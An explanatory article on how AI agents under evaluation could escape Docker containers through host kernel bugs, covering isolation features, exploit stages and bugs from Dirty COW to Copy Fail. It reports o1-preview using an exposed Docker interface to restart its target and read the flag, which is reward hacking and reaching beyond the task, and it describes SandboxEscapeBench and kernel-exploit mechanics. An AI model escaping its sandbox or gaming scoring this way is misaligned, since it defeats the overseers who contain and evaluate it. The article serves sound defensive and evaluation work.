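# Container escape through host kernel vulnerabilities during AI agent evaluations

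## What does a container isolate, and what does it share with its host?

Container escape occurs when code inside a container gains unauthorized access to the machine outside it, called the host. A container is a group of ordinary processes (running programs) with a restricted view of the host. Engineers use containers to keep programs apart with little overhead. People who test AI agents also use them, because an agent is a language model that runs commands and acts on the results, and nobody knows beforehand which commands it will choose. All the containers on a host share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the machine. A kernel bug can therefore let code in one container take over the whole host, and some evaluators ask agents to exploit such bugs.

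### How an agent evaluation runs

The model under test runs outside the container, usually on its developer's servers. It produces text, including requests to use a tool, most often a shell (the program that executes typed commands). A separate program, the evaluation harness, executes each requested command in an isolated environment called a sandbox and returns the output to the model, which then picks its next command. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built its open-source harness, Inspect, this way. UK AISI's August 2025 post *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in. The separation covers only work sent to the sandbox. According to the Inspect manual, UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the code of a custom tool or scorer runs in the harness's own process,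 and only the operations it explicitly sends to the container run there.

Cybersecurity evaluations often use the capture-the-flag format from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and whoever produces the string has solved the task, so a program can do the scoring. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) presents one such benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench. The agent gets a shell in a container and a tool for submitting its answer. The flag is in a file on the machine outside, and the harness compares the submission with it character by character. The paper's claim that this kind of scoring prevents reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the task as intended, seems too strong. During development, Marchand and colleagues found four unplanned routes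 to the flag, two of which used default login credentials on the outer machine, and they had to analyse transcripts to check that successful runs had followed the intended path.

Harnesses also run many attempts in parallel. Inspect gives each attempt its own sandbox and, when the sandboxes are Docker containers, runs up to two per processor by default. A machine with 32 processors may therefore run 64 sandboxes at once, all on one kernel.

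### User mode, kernel mode and system calls

A processor runs most of a program's instructions without involving the kernel, because checking each one in software would be far too slow. The processor itself limits what a program can do, based on the current privilege level. The x86-64 chips in most servers store this level in a register, according to *Kernel*, course notes from Harvard's CS 61. The level is 0 while the kernel is running (kernel mode) and 3 while any other program is running (user mode). Some instructions, such as those that reconfigure the machine's timer, work only in kernel mode. If a program in user mode tries one, the processor raises a fault and switches to the kernel, which generally kills the program.

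Programs still need files, memory and network connections, which they request from the kernel through system calls. *Mechanism*, a textbook chapter (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), describes the steps. To open a file, a program puts the number of the "open" call and its arguments, such as the file's name, in agreed places and executes a special trap instruction. That instruction raises the privilege level to kernel mode and, in the same step, jumps to an address that the kernel fixed when the machine started. Because the program cannot choose the address, it cannot bypass a permission check by jumping to a point just after it. The kernel checks the number and the arguments, does the work if the program has permission, and returns to the program, lowering the privilege level.

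This isolation depends on the kernel's code being correct. The Arpaci-Dusseaus give the example of a program that makes a system call to write out data and passes an address inside the kernel's own memory. If the kernel fails to check the address, the program can read everything the kernel can, including the memory of every other program on the machine.

Early Unix systems had around twenty system calls, and Linux now has more than 300. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* gives the size of the Linux kernel as 40 million lines of C and treats every system call as an entry point into it. Much of that is driver code that a given machine never loads, so the figure overstates what a single container can reach, but the rest is still a very large amount of code to get right.

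### What each part of a container does

Docker and similar programs build containers from several independent kernel features. Linux has no single feature called a container, and the training text *Deep dive into container internals* shows that searching the kernel's source code for the word finds nothing relevant.

Namespaces limit what processes can see by giving a group of them its own version of a resource that the whole machine would otherwise share. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, which cover process IDs, mounted file systems, network devices, user and group IDs, hostnames, some clocks, certain channels between processes, and the root of the control-group hierarchy. Red Hat's *Linux Capabilities and Seccomp* notes that a process can have ID 1 inside a container and an ordinary ID outside it. Both IDs refer to the same process, which runs on the host like any other.

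Docker points out that the date and the kernel's keyring, a store for cryptographic keys and similar secrets, have no namespace, so it has to keep containers away from both by other means. A user namespace can map a container's root user (the administrator) to an unprivileged user on the host, but Docker leaves this mapping off by default. Without it, root in the container has the same user ID as root on the host, and only Docker's other controls limit what it can do.

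Control groups measure and cap the processor time, memory and disk traffic that processes use. A sample configuration in the Inspect manual, for example, limits a container to one processor and half a gigabyte of memory. These caps stop a runaway agent from using up resources that other containers need, but according to Docker, control groups do not prevent one container from accessing another's data.

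Linux divides root's power into capabilities that can be granted separately. A web server, for example, can be allowed to open a low-numbered network port without getting any of root's other powers. Docker starts containers with a short list of capabilities and drops the rest, so even root in a default container cannot load new code into the kernel or mount a file system. An operator can restrict the agent further by running it as an ordinary user. UK AISI advises against relying on this to contain an adversarial model, since a capable one may get root inside its container anyway.

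Seccomp is a filter on system calls. Docker's default filter disables around 44 of the 300-odd calls, and a program that tries one of them gets a "permission denied" error. Docker blocks one call because it caused an early container breakout, and it blocks the three calls of io_uring, an interface for fast input and output, because attackers could use vulnerabilities in it to break out. A rule added in 2026 blocks the kernel's cryptographic interface in response to the bug CVE-2026-31431. Docker's filter also stops processes in a container from creating user namespaces, which dropping capabilities does not prevent because Linux has let unprivileged users create them since version 3.8. But the filter has to let ordinary software run, so it leaves more than 250 calls open.

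Security modules such as AppArmor and SELinux further restrict what a process may do, according to a policy the operator writes. Docker supplies a template for AppArmor. Landlock, a newer module, restricts the file paths a process can reach. NVIDIA's *AI agent sandbox kernel level not container level* recommends it because its rules still bind an agent that has escaped its namespaces. The rules continue to bind the agent as long as the kernel itself is intact.

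The host's kernel enforces namespaces, control groups, capabilities, seccomp filters and security policies. These mechanisms consist of records in the kernel's memory and the kernel code that checks those records, so an attacker who controls the kernel can bypass all of them at once. Docker warns on its security page that the default capabilities and mounts may isolate a container incompletely, either on their own or in combination with kernel vulnerabilities.

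### An image has no kernel in it

A container image is the packaged set of programs, libraries and configuration files from which a container starts. Harvard's CS 61 defines an operating system as a privileged kernel plus the unprivileged programs and libraries that work with it. An image supplies only the unprivileged part, but it is easy to mistake for a whole operating system, partly because images carry the names of operating systems.

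Suppose a Fedora host runs two containers, one from an Ubuntu image and one from a Debian image. They have different library versions and configuration files, and a user who logs in to each will think of them as two systems. But the host's kernel handles system calls from both, so a command that looks up the kernel version will print the version of Fedora's kernel in either container.

Rebuilding the Ubuntu image with the latest updates does not update the kernel. MariaDB's *Docker Security Concerns* notes that any security bug in the host's kernel is also present in the containers. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to support the features Inspect needs, but it does not check the host's kernel for security bugs. UK AISI leaves security updates for Docker, the container runtime and the host's operating system to whoever runs the evaluation.

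### Virtual machines and the interface they expose

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer that runs its own kernel. A hypervisor is the software that runs VMs and keeps them apart, with the processor's help. A microVM, such as those Firecracker creates, is a VM with few simulated devices, built to start fast and use little memory.

A container exposes more of the host's kernel to the code inside it than a virtual machine does. When an agent in a container reads a file, the host's kernel interprets the file's path, checks permissions, looks in its caches and runs its file-system code. In a virtual machine, the machine's own kernel does this work and, if the data is not already in memory, requests numbered blocks from a simulated disk, so the host never handles the path or the permissions. According to shayon.dev, containers on one host share its network code, file-system caches and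 memory allocators, whereas stronger forms of isolation move these into the sandbox and expose a much simpler interface, such as reading and writing raw blocks.

An agent that exploits a kernel bug inside a virtual machine therefore gains control of only that machine's kernel, and must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Hypervisors have bugs too, but they expose a narrower interface to attackers than a kernel does.

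Operators often combine containers and virtual machines. A container's host can itself be a virtual machine, so code that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, UK AISI's summary of SandboxEscapeBench, describes this arrangement for the benchmark. Docker's newer sandboxes for AI agents give each agent a separate kernel behind a hypervisor.

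### Three causes of escape

An agent can escape a container because someone configured the container carelessly, because the container runtime (the software that creates containers) has a bug, or because the host's kernel has a bug. Each cause has a different remedy, but discussions of "sandbox escape" often don't distinguish between them.

The best-known example of careless configuration in an AI evaluation comes from OpenAI's *o1 system card*, published in September 2024. It describes how a version of o1-preview without the final safety training attempted a capture-the-flag task. The model was supposed to attack software in another container, but a bug in OpenAI's infrastructure had kept that container from starting. Unable to connect, the model scanned the network and found the host's Docker control interface, which a configuration mistake had left reachable. It used the interface to list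 the running containers and briefly tried to find out why its target had failed. It then started a new copy of the target with a command to print the flag, and read the flag from the logs.

This did not involve a kernel bug. The model had access to an interface that, according to Docker, lets users start a container with unrestricted access to the host's files, so it could in principle have gone much further. The host was a virtual machine, and OpenAI says the security of its evaluation infrastructure did not rely on either the container or the virtual machine's boundary. It describes the behaviour as benign, and also as an example of a model gathering more resources when its goal proved impossible. OpenAI reports in the December edition of its *o1 system card* (2024) that it did not see this reward hacking again in the final o1.

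Docker now refuses to start if an operator exposes its control interface over plain, unencrypted HTTP. Inspect blocks configurations that let a container write to the host's files, but UK AISI notes that privileged containers and exposed Docker sockets (local connections to the same control interface) can still give an agent access to the host. Network isolation can also fail without a container escape. In July 2026 the evaluation company Irregular notified OpenAI that a misconfiguration had given models internet access during capture-the-flag tasks in which, according to the instructions, they had none.

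CVE-2019-5736, from February 2019, is the standard example of a runtime bug. It affected runc, the program that Docker and other container software use to start containers. Code in a container could overwrite the host's copy of runc and so gain root on the host. The bug was in runc, not the kernel, and a new version of runc fixed it.

Dirty COW, from 2016, is a bug in the kernel itself, a timing error in the code that manages memory. Fixing such a bug requires patching the host's kernel. Marchand and colleagues classify their 18 tasks somewhat differently, by layer of software. Four concern orchestration (the software that manages containers across many machines), eight the runtime and six the kernel. Their runtime layer includes exposed Docker sockets, which are configuration mistakes. Their kernel layer includes namespace escapes and the abuse of control groups as well as exploits of kernel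 code, so an agent that succeeds on a "kernel" task has not necessarily exploited a kernel bug.

If an agent can reach a bug in the host's kernel through system calls that the container has to allow, it may be able to take over the host, even when the operator has configured every container correctly and kept runc up to date.

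## How does a kernel bug let code in a container take over the host?

An attack on the host's kernel from inside a container has four stages. The attacker's code must reach the vulnerable part of the kernel, trigger the bug, use it to gain an ability such as writing to off-limits memory, and use that ability to escape the container. The container's settings matter most in the first stage, because they determine how much of the kernel the code can reach. Their importance is lowest in the last stage, when the attacker can change the kernel's records of them.

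### From a faulty line of code to control of the host

To exploit a kernel bug, an attacker must make the kernel run the code that contains it, usually through a system call. Some kernel code runs only for callers with a particular capability, or only when a certain device is present. *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (Lin, Lei et al., 2018) tested an exploit that attacks the driver for a USB music device. It failed in a container because containers do not normally have access to such a device.

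*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) checked which of 14 kernel features used in past exploits could be reached by code inside five sandbox products. Code in Daytona, the only one of the five built on ordinary containers, could reach 11 of them, and the paper found no seccomp filter on the container's initial process. It warns that a reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, since that also depends on the kernel's version and on other restrictions.

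Code in the container triggers the bug by putting the kernel into a situation its programmers did not plan for. In a use-after-free bug, the kernel keeps using memory that it has already released for other data. In a race condition, two operations overlap in an order that the kernel's code does not handle. The immediate result is often a kernel crash, which stops every container but gives the attacker no control over the host.

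Turning a kernel crash into a useful capability is a separate problem from causing the crash, and often harder. Exploit writers call such a capability a primitive. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on five primitives: finding where the kernel's code is in memory, redirecting the kernel to run code at a chosen address, reading a piece of the kernel's data, overwriting a piece of it, and writing any chosen value to any chosen address. To check the last of these, the test software picks a new address and value for each task and accepts only that exact write. In these tests, agents often caused a crash but failed to turn it into the required primitive.

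Even a limited ability to write to memory can be enough. *Aftershock* (2026) analyses 17 working exploits that AI agents built for Android's kernel, a version of Linux, and reports that ten could write any value anywhere. Four could write anywhere but had little choice of value (some could only reduce an existing number), and three could write any value but only in certain places.

Kernels and processors have defences against this stage. Linux loads its kernel at a random address each time the machine starts, so an attacker usually has to find that address first. Processors can also block the kernel from running code or using data in an ordinary program's memory. Lin and colleagues found that attackers could usually get around these protections from inside a container.

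The last stage is possible because of how the kernel keeps track of processes. The kernel keeps a record of each process in memory, and that record points to another that holds the process's credentials. Howells's *Credentials in Linux* explains that these include user and group IDs, capabilities, and a link to any labels that security modules use. Normally a process can change only its own credentials. The kernel copies them, makes and checks the changes, and then switches the process to the new copy. The process's record also points to a list of the process's namespaces.

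When a process asks to open a file, the kernel checks its records of the process's user ID, capabilities and namespaces to decide what the process can see and do. It does not separately check whether those records are genuine, so an attacker who can write to kernel memory can give a process root's user ID, every capability and the host's namespaces. The kernel will then treat the process, which was already running on the host, as one of the host's own root processes.

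In 2018 attackers mostly changed credentials indirectly, by getting the kernel to run its own routine for installing new ones. The 11 most successful exploits in the study by Lin and colleagues all ended this way. The researchers added a check to the routine, in fewer than ten lines of code, that refused any request from a container for more privileges, and all 11 exploits then failed. They called it "nearly impossible" to overwrite the credentials directly, but later conceded that an attacker who had located the process's record could do it. *Harvest Season for SLUB* (2026) describes an exploit that bypasses the routine by making a process's record point to root's credentials, so the check would not have stopped it.

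### Corrupting kernel memory and altering cached files

The exploits above corrupt the kernel's memory, which can give an attacker control of the kernel's data or the code it runs. These exploits tend to be fragile. They may depend on exact timing or on one kernel build, and a failed attempt can crash the machine.

Another family of bugs lets a process change the contents of files that it only has permission to read. These bugs affect the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copies of file contents. Processes that read the same file share one copy, so if an attacker alters it, they all get the altered contents, even though the kernel still enforces permissions correctly.

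Dirty Pipe, from 2022, and Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) both belong to this family. Copy Fail, which Juno Im's team disclosed on April 29, 2026, is the bug that led Docker to block the kernel's cryptographic interface. Im (2026) explains in *Copy Fail* that the cryptographic code treated part of the page cache as scratch memory it could safely overwrite, so an ordinary user could change the cached copy of any readable file, four bytes at a time. Unlike a memory corruption exploit, Im writes, this one works the same way every time and never has to run the attacker's code in the kernel. According to Docker (2026), it works on every unpatched Linux kernel released since 2017.

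Namespaces do not divide up the page cache, so containers with separate views of the file system can still read the same cached data. This happens because an image consists of layers, and container software keeps one copy of each layer on a host, however many images use it. Im gives the example of a payment service whose image builds on a standard Python image. A container running the payment service and a container running plain Python read the same Python files from the same cache.

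This sharing is normally safe because when a container tries to change a file from a shared layer, the file system first makes a private copy and changes that instead. Copy Fail bypasses the normal procedure for writing to a file, so it changes the shared cached copy. The file on disk does not change, so a scanner that checks disks or images will find nothing wrong. The change lasts until the kernel discards the cached data.

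Red Hat tested this in July 2026 by running the exploit in an ordinary container. A second container on the same machine then read the altered text from a marker file. The exploit failed in a container with its own kernel. Red Hat's results table describes the first outcome as "host compromised", but the test showed only that a neighbouring container had read false data. Nobody had obtained root on the host. Im did obtain root on a machine running Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many machines), but had to alter a program that the host runs as root and then wait for the host to run it.

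Contamination between containers is a problem for an evaluation even if no agent reaches the host. When a harness starts 64 containers from one image, all 64 usually read the same cached files, so an agent that exploits a bug of this kind could change what the agents in the other 63 read or run.

### Root in a container and root on the host

Unlike container escape, local privilege escalation means only going from an ordinary account on a machine to root. A kernel bug can allow either or both, and public descriptions of bugs often don't distinguish between them.

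Gaining root in a container is different from escaping it. In most SandboxEscapeBench tasks, Marchand and colleagues give the agent root in its container from the start, and it still has to escape. Root in a default container has only some of the host root's capabilities (14 of 38 at the time of the 2018 study) and sees the container's files instead of the host's. An exploit that only turns an ordinary user into this kind of root would therefore give most of these agents no new privileges.

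Dirty COW, the 2016 bug, shows that whether an attacker can escape a container can depend on the particular exploit. Lin and colleagues tested five exploits for it, all of which gained root access by altering files connected with the root account. Inside a container, these exploits altered the container's files rather than the host's, and the programs they then ran as root had only the container's 14 capabilities, so all five failed to escape. Yet *Comparing Security and Efficiency of WebAssembly and Linux Containers in Kubernetes* (2024) describes Dirty COW as an exploit for container escape. Both can be right, since an attacker can use one bug in several ways, and the failure of one exploit in a container does not show that the bug is harmless there.

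A bug that gives an attacker wide control of kernel memory can let them both become root and escape the container, because they can use it to change the process's credentials and its namespaces. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes such a bug, CVE-2025-38617, which had been in the kernel's networking code since 2005. An ordinary user could exploit it to become root and escape a container.

Other exploits need a further step. If an exploit replaces a process's credentials but doesn't change its namespaces, the process has all of root's powers but its view of the filesystem is still limited to the container's files. It must then enter the host's namespaces or reach the host's files another way, which is usually the easier part because the process has every capability. With a page-cache bug, the extra step is getting the host to run an altered file.

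Studies also differ in what they count as success. Lin and colleagues required root with all 38 capabilities, while SandboxEscapeBench requires a flag from the host.

### What default containers stopped in 2018

Lin and colleagues tested how well containers withstand real attacks. In October 2017 they collected the 400 newest Linux exploits from a public database, 100 from each of its four categories. They discarded exploits that were unlikely to apply to containers, such as attacks on web browsers, and kept 223. They then removed 41 that did not work even on ordinary Linux, along with most of the duplicates, and tested the remaining 88 with Docker's default settings.

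| Effect of the exploit | Worked on ordinary Linux | Also worked with a default container |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking sensitive information | 6 | 5 |
| Remote control of a program | 31 | 31 |
| Denial of service | 15 | 11 |
| Privilege escalation | 37 | 4 |
| All exploits (one had two effects) | 88 | 50 |

The relevant figure for escape is the 4 out of 37 privilege escalations, all four of which exploited the kernel. The study's best-known result, a total of 50 out of 88 (57%), mostly counts outside attacks on web applications and other programs that happened to be running in a container. These attacks took over or disrupted the program, and the container made little difference because it was never meant to protect the program from its own bugs. The total is easy to misread, and *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey, presents it as the share of common vulnerabilities that can breach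 a default container.

Capabilities, seccomp and security modules together blocked 32 of the 37 exploits. Namespaces and control groups blocked eight, but the other defences would have stopped seven of those anyway. Capabilities accounted for much of the blocking, in two ways. Some kernel code runs only for processes with the right capability. The capabilities that any process in the container can normally acquire are also limited, so many exploits produced only the weak kind of root, and the researchers counted them as failures. The four exploits that succeeded got past this limit by making the kernel install new credentials.

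When the researchers gave the container the capability to administer networks, seven more exploits worked, for a total of 11 out of 37. They considered this setting realistic because software in containers sometimes has to configure network addresses or firewalls.

The defences also depend on one another. Some exploits needed to mount a file system, which both seccomp and AppArmor forbade, so an operator could relax either one without letting those exploits through. But the Dirty COW exploits could succeed if an operator relaxed the file-system isolation or granted all capabilities, even if the other defence stayed in place.

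Blocking a single feature can remove a large share of attacks. Google pays researchers for working exploits of the Linux kernel, and 60% of the submissions in one year used io_uring, the fast input and output interface that Docker's filter now blocks (Google, 2023). Google restricted it in its own products too. But a feature can be hard to block without breaking other programs. After Copy Fail, Docker first changed its seccomp filter, then found that an older system call could also reach the same kernel code. Seccomp could not inspect enough of that call's arguments to block only the dangerous requests, and blocking the whole call broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Docker restored the call and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, which check each request later, when the kernel is about to carry it out. On hosts using neither module, the older call could still reach the vulnerable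 code.

The figure of 4 out of 37 probably understates how vulnerable those containers were. The researchers ran unmodified exploits written for ordinary Linux, whereas an attacker who knows that the target is in a container can adapt the exploit. If an exploit worked on several versions of Linux, they also chose the version with the most security features. The figure can't be applied to today's containers, because the researchers used Docker 17.09 and all the exploits came from 2016 and 2017. Since then, Docker's defaults have become stricter and attackers have found new bugs.

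### Why user namespaces cut both ways

An ordinary user can often create a user namespace to obtain a restricted form of the network capability that let seven more exploits succeed. According to Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, a process that creates a user namespace receives every capability inside it and none outside. The process can then administer things that belong to the namespace, such as a private network. It cannot set the machine's clock or load code into the kernel, because these actions affect the whole machine and require capabilities in the host's original user namespace.

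User namespaces can make a container safer by mapping its root user to an unprivileged user on the host. iximiuz Labs, a training site, points out that this helps when the container is misconfigured or its runtime has a bug, since a process that escapes will probably have few privileges on the host. The mapping offers much less protection against a bug that gives an attacker control of kernel memory, since the attacker can then undo it.

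User namespaces also give ordinary users access to more of the kernel. The capabilities apply only inside the namespace, but they let a process reach more code in the host's kernel. If a process sets firewall rules for its private network, for example, the host's firewall code handles those rules, and a bug in that code can affect the whole machine. Ubuntu's developers made this argument in 2023, when they announced restrictions on user namespaces. They cited a Google report in which 44% of the exploits needed user namespaces.

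Edera's *Kubernetes Finally Has User Namespace Support. The Shared Kernel Problem Remains* tested 40 kernel operations from an unprivileged container on Amazon's Kubernetes service. The container could reach 8 of them without user namespaces and 27 with them, an increase of about 238% (Edera says 262%). Edera also counted 40 vulnerabilities over five years that attackers could reach only with user namespaces enabled, 18 of them in the kernel's firewall code. Edera sells a product that gives each workload its own kernel, so it has an interest in making shared kernels look dangerous. The size of the increase also depends on which 40 operations it chose, but an increase is expected from how user namespaces work. Edera still recommends that operators running workloads for several customers turn on the user namespace support that became generally available in Kubernetes 1.36.

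Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating two settings as one. An operator can put a container in a user namespace, which weakens the container's root user. The operator can separately decide whether processes in the container may create more user namespaces, and creating them exposes the extra kernel code. By default, Docker neither puts containers in a user namespace nor lets their processes create one. Ubuntu limits creation program by program, because browsers and other software use user namespaces to build their own sandboxes. According to Openwall (2025), this limit became the default in version 24.04.

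Stopping processes from creating user namespaces removes many ways to attack the kernel, but not all of them. Copy Fail, for example, needed no user namespace and no capabilities beyond those of a default container. Google offers researchers an extra $20,000 for a kernel exploit that works without user namespaces, presumably because such exploits are harder to find.

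## What did Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe and the namespace-related bugs make possible?

Dirty COW (2016) and Dirty Pipe (2022) let ordinary users change files they only had permission to read. Four kernel bugs from the spring of 2026, called Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, Fragnesia and DirtyDecrypt, do the same. Two other bugs from 2022, CVE-2022-0492 and CVE-2022-0185, let ordinary users attack the host through features that Linux had once reserved for administrators. Docker's default settings blocked both, but not Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe or (until Docker changed the settings) Copy Fail.

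### Dirty COW

A program can ask the kernel for a private view of a file. The program may change what it sees in that view but never the file itself. Making a full copy for every program would waste memory, so the kernel uses copy-on-write, the "COW" in Dirty COW. All the programs start by reading the same pages of the page cache (a page is the unit in which the kernel manages memory, usually four kilobytes). When one of them writes to a page, the kernel first makes a private copy of that page and puts the change there.

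Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195) was a mistake in how the kernel handled copy-on-write for writes that arrived through interfaces meant for debuggers. The kernel first made a private copy of the page, then looked the page up again to write to it. The copy still had the file's read-only setting, so the second lookup would have failed and sent the kernel back to the first step in an endless loop. To prevent this, after making the copy, the kernel cleared the flag that marked the access as a write. The second lookup then counted as a read and succeeded, which was safe as long as the private copy still existed.

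But a program can also tell the kernel that it no longer needs part of its memory, and the kernel then discards the private copy. If this happened between the two steps, the second lookup found no copy. By then the kernel was treating the access as a read, which doesn't require a copy, so it fetched the original page from the page cache and wrote the attacker's data into it.

To exploit Dirty COW, an attacker had to make two operations overlap, but could try as many times as necessary. The window was fairly wide because the kernel let other work run each time it repeated the lookup, and the attack was reliable even on a single-core machine. The attacker could then change any readable file, including programs that run as root. The kernel also marked the page as changed and later saved it to disk, so Dirty COW's effects last longer than those of the later bugs, most of which alter only the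 copy in memory.

Default containers did not block Dirty COW, because Docker's filter at the time stopped one of the debugging interfaces but left another open. The five exploits that Lin and colleagues tested failed to escape because they changed files belonging to the container. Another public exploit could escape because it altered a small block of code that the kernel supplies to every process on the machine, including root's processes on the host.

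OHWR's *Fix dirty COW vulnerability in the linux kernel (CVE-2016-5195)* dates the bug to Linux 2.6.22, released in 2007, and credits Phil Oester with finding it. Attackers were already using the bug when he found it. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2016-5195* lists 4.8.3 as the first fixed version and records attacks in October 2016. Some form of the bug is probably older than 2007, because Linus Torvalds wrote in the fix's commit message that he had tried to fix the problem "(badly)" eleven years earlier. A later change undid that work due to problems on IBM mainframes. According to Torvalds, the race was purely theoretical then and became easier to trigger as developers made memory management scale better. The 2016 fix keeps the flag that marks the access as a write and adds a separate flag to record that the kernel has already made a copy.

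### Dirty Pipe

A pipe is a one-way channel that one program writes data into and another reads from. The kernel holds the data in pages, and if the last page has room left, it appends new data there. A program can also feed a file into a pipe with the splice system call. To avoid copying the data, the kernel then gives the pipe a reference to the file's page in the page cache. Other processes may be reading that page, so the kernel must never append to it.

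Kellermann's *The Dirty Pipe Vulnerability* explains how the kernel came to break this rule. In 2016 a developer added code that created pipe entries without setting their "flags" field, so each entry kept the value left by the previous one in the same slot. This was harmless at the time because none of the existing flags did anything important. In 2020, a code cleanup in Linux 5.8 turned the permission to append into a flag. An entry that referred to a cached file could then inherit that permission from an ordinary entry that had used the slot earlier, and the next data a program wrote to the pipe would overwrite the file's cached contents.

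Dirty COW worked only if two operations overlapped, but Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) needed no race because a leftover flag stayed in place until the program wrote to the pipe. An attacker could change almost any part of a readable file but could not make it longer. The attack worked even on immutable files and read-only disks, because the kernel can always write to its own page cache and writing to a pipe involves no check of a file's permissions.

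Ordinary software had been triggering Dirty Pipe by accident. Kellermann worked on a web-hosting system whose customers began reporting damaged log files in April 2021. Months later he found 37 such files from a three-month period, all ending in the same eight bytes. The bytes were the start of a ZIP header from another program, which had no permission to change the logs. He eventually found that an attack depended on neither timing nor a privileged process writing to the file, though he had at first assumed it would need both.

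Max Kellermann identified Dirty Pipe on February 19, 2022, and reported it with a patch the next day. Fixed kernels came out on February 23, and he published the details on March 7. The bug had been exploitable for about a year and a half, although the underlying omission was more than five years old. GCVE's (2022) vulnerability record includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that attackers were exploiting the bug.

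A default container could do everything Dirty Pipe required, since pipes are too basic for Docker to block. Im mentions a working escape that the monitoring company Datadog built using the bug. It altered runc, the program that starts containers. After the runc bug of 2019, runc's developers gave each container a private copy of the program. For efficiency, they later replaced the copy with a read-only view of the host's own runc, which all containers could share in the page cache. That change helped make the escape possible, because Dirty Pipe lets attackers write to read-only files.

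### Two bugs that user namespaces exposed

CVE-2022-0492 was a flaw in the first version of control groups, the kernel feature that limits resource use. When the last process leaves a group, the kernel can run a clean-up program as root on the host, outside every container. Only the host's administrator is supposed to choose this program, but the kernel enforced that rule only through root's ownership of the file containing the setting. It did not check whether a process changing the setting had administrator rights on the host.

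That was reasonable when the feature appeared in 2008, because only a real administrator could get at the file. It stopped being reasonable in 2013, when Linux began letting unprivileged users create user namespaces. A process in a container could now become the administrator of a new namespace and use that position to open its own view of the control groups. Root in an ordinary Docker container has the same user ID as root on the host, so the ownership check passed, and the process could have the kernel run a program of its choice as root on the host. This is a complete escape that requires no memory corruption or race condition. Containers that an operator had granted broad administrative capabilities could already escape this way, and the bug made it possible for containers without those capabilities.

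The fix, in February 2022, made the kernel check for the required capability in the host's original user namespace, a check that had been missing for about 14 years. Docker's defaults blocked the bug in two places, since seccomp stopped the container from creating the user namespace and AppArmor or SELinux stopped it from mounting the control groups. A container with none of these protections was exposed. This was more likely on Kubernetes, which does not apply a seccomp filter unless the operator enables one.

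CVE-2022-0185 was an arithmetic error. A program that sets up a file system passes options to the kernel, which collects them in a fixed-size area of memory and must reject any that don't fit. The kernel calculated the remaining space by subtracting the space already used from the total, but it used a type of number that cannot go below zero. When the area was almost full, the result wrapped around to a very large number, so the kernel accepted options that didn't fit and wrote past the end of the area into other kernel data.

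CVE-2022-0185 let an attacker corrupt kernel memory and, with more work, take over the host. The bug appeared in Linux 5.1 in 2019 and was fixed in January 2022. To exploit it, a process needed administrator rights in a user namespace, though not necessarily the host's. Docker's seccomp filter blocked the attack by stopping containers from creating user namespaces, but Kubernetes containers without a filter were exposed. The researchers who found the bug used it to break out of a container in Google's programme for kernel exploits. CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in August 2024.

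### Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a mistake in the interface through which ordinary programs use the kernel's cryptographic code. The code should only read from its input and should write only to the output area that the program supplies. Voss traces the bug to three changes, each of them correct in isolation:

- In 2011, developers added a routine for encrypted network traffic that briefly used four bytes of its output area as scratch space.
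- In 2015, the interface began accepting file data through splice. As LWN explains, the kernel does not duplicate the file's pages in this case, so the cryptographic code receives references to the same memory from which every other program reads the file.
- In 2017, an optimisation let the code work "in place", using the same memory for input and output.

After the third change, the scratch bytes could be written to the cached copy of a file. As with Dirty Pipe, the exploit does not depend on a race condition, and the modification stays in memory because the kernel does not mark the page as altered. The fix reverts the 2017 optimisation and separates input and output again.

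Sources disagree slightly about the first affected version. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) gives Linux 4.17 and dates it to 2017, but 4.17 came out in 2018. Arch Linux's *CVE-2026-31431 log* gives 4.14, which did come out in 2017 and is more likely to be right. Either way, the bug was exploitable for more than eight years. Fixes were available in versions 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0 when The Hacker News (2026) reported on the bug at the start of May.

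Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found Copy Fail with the help of Theori's AI tool, Xint Code. Lee suspected that passing cached pages into the cryptographic code by reference might have produced bugs, and the tool then scanned that whole part of the kernel in about an hour. In *Copy Fail and Its Descendants*, Rice (2026) counts more than 300 public code repositories claiming to offer new versions of the published exploit, of which fewer than 15% added anything substantial.

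A default Docker container could reach the bug until Docker blocked the cryptographic interface, which few programs in containers use.

### Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

Other researchers looked for the same mistake elsewhere in the kernel. Hyunwoo Kim reported Dirty Frag to the kernel's developers within about a day of Copy Fail's disclosure, and Kuan-Ting Chen reported it independently on April 30.

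Dirty Frag consists of two bugs in networking code. CVE-2026-43284 is in the code for ESP, a protocol that encrypts traffic for some virtual private networks (VPNs). CVE-2026-43500 is in the code for RxRPC, a protocol used mainly by the networked Andrew File System. The code for both protocols decrypts incoming packets in place. This is safe if the kernel owns the packet's memory, but a program can use splice to send a packet that references a file's cached pages. If the receiver is on the same machine, the kernel overwrites those pages when it decrypts the packet. Field Effect dates the ESP mistake to January 2017 and the RxRPC mistake to June 2023.

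The exploit seems to combine the two bugs because each works on systems where the other is out of reach. Tok (2026), in *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability*, says instead that neither is reliable enough alone to give full root access. That seems too strong, because the first published exploit used only the ESP bug, together with a way around AppArmor's restriction on user namespaces. Ubuntu's notice, *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (Stanescu, 2026), also treats the two as independent and warns that blocking one leaves the other exploitable.

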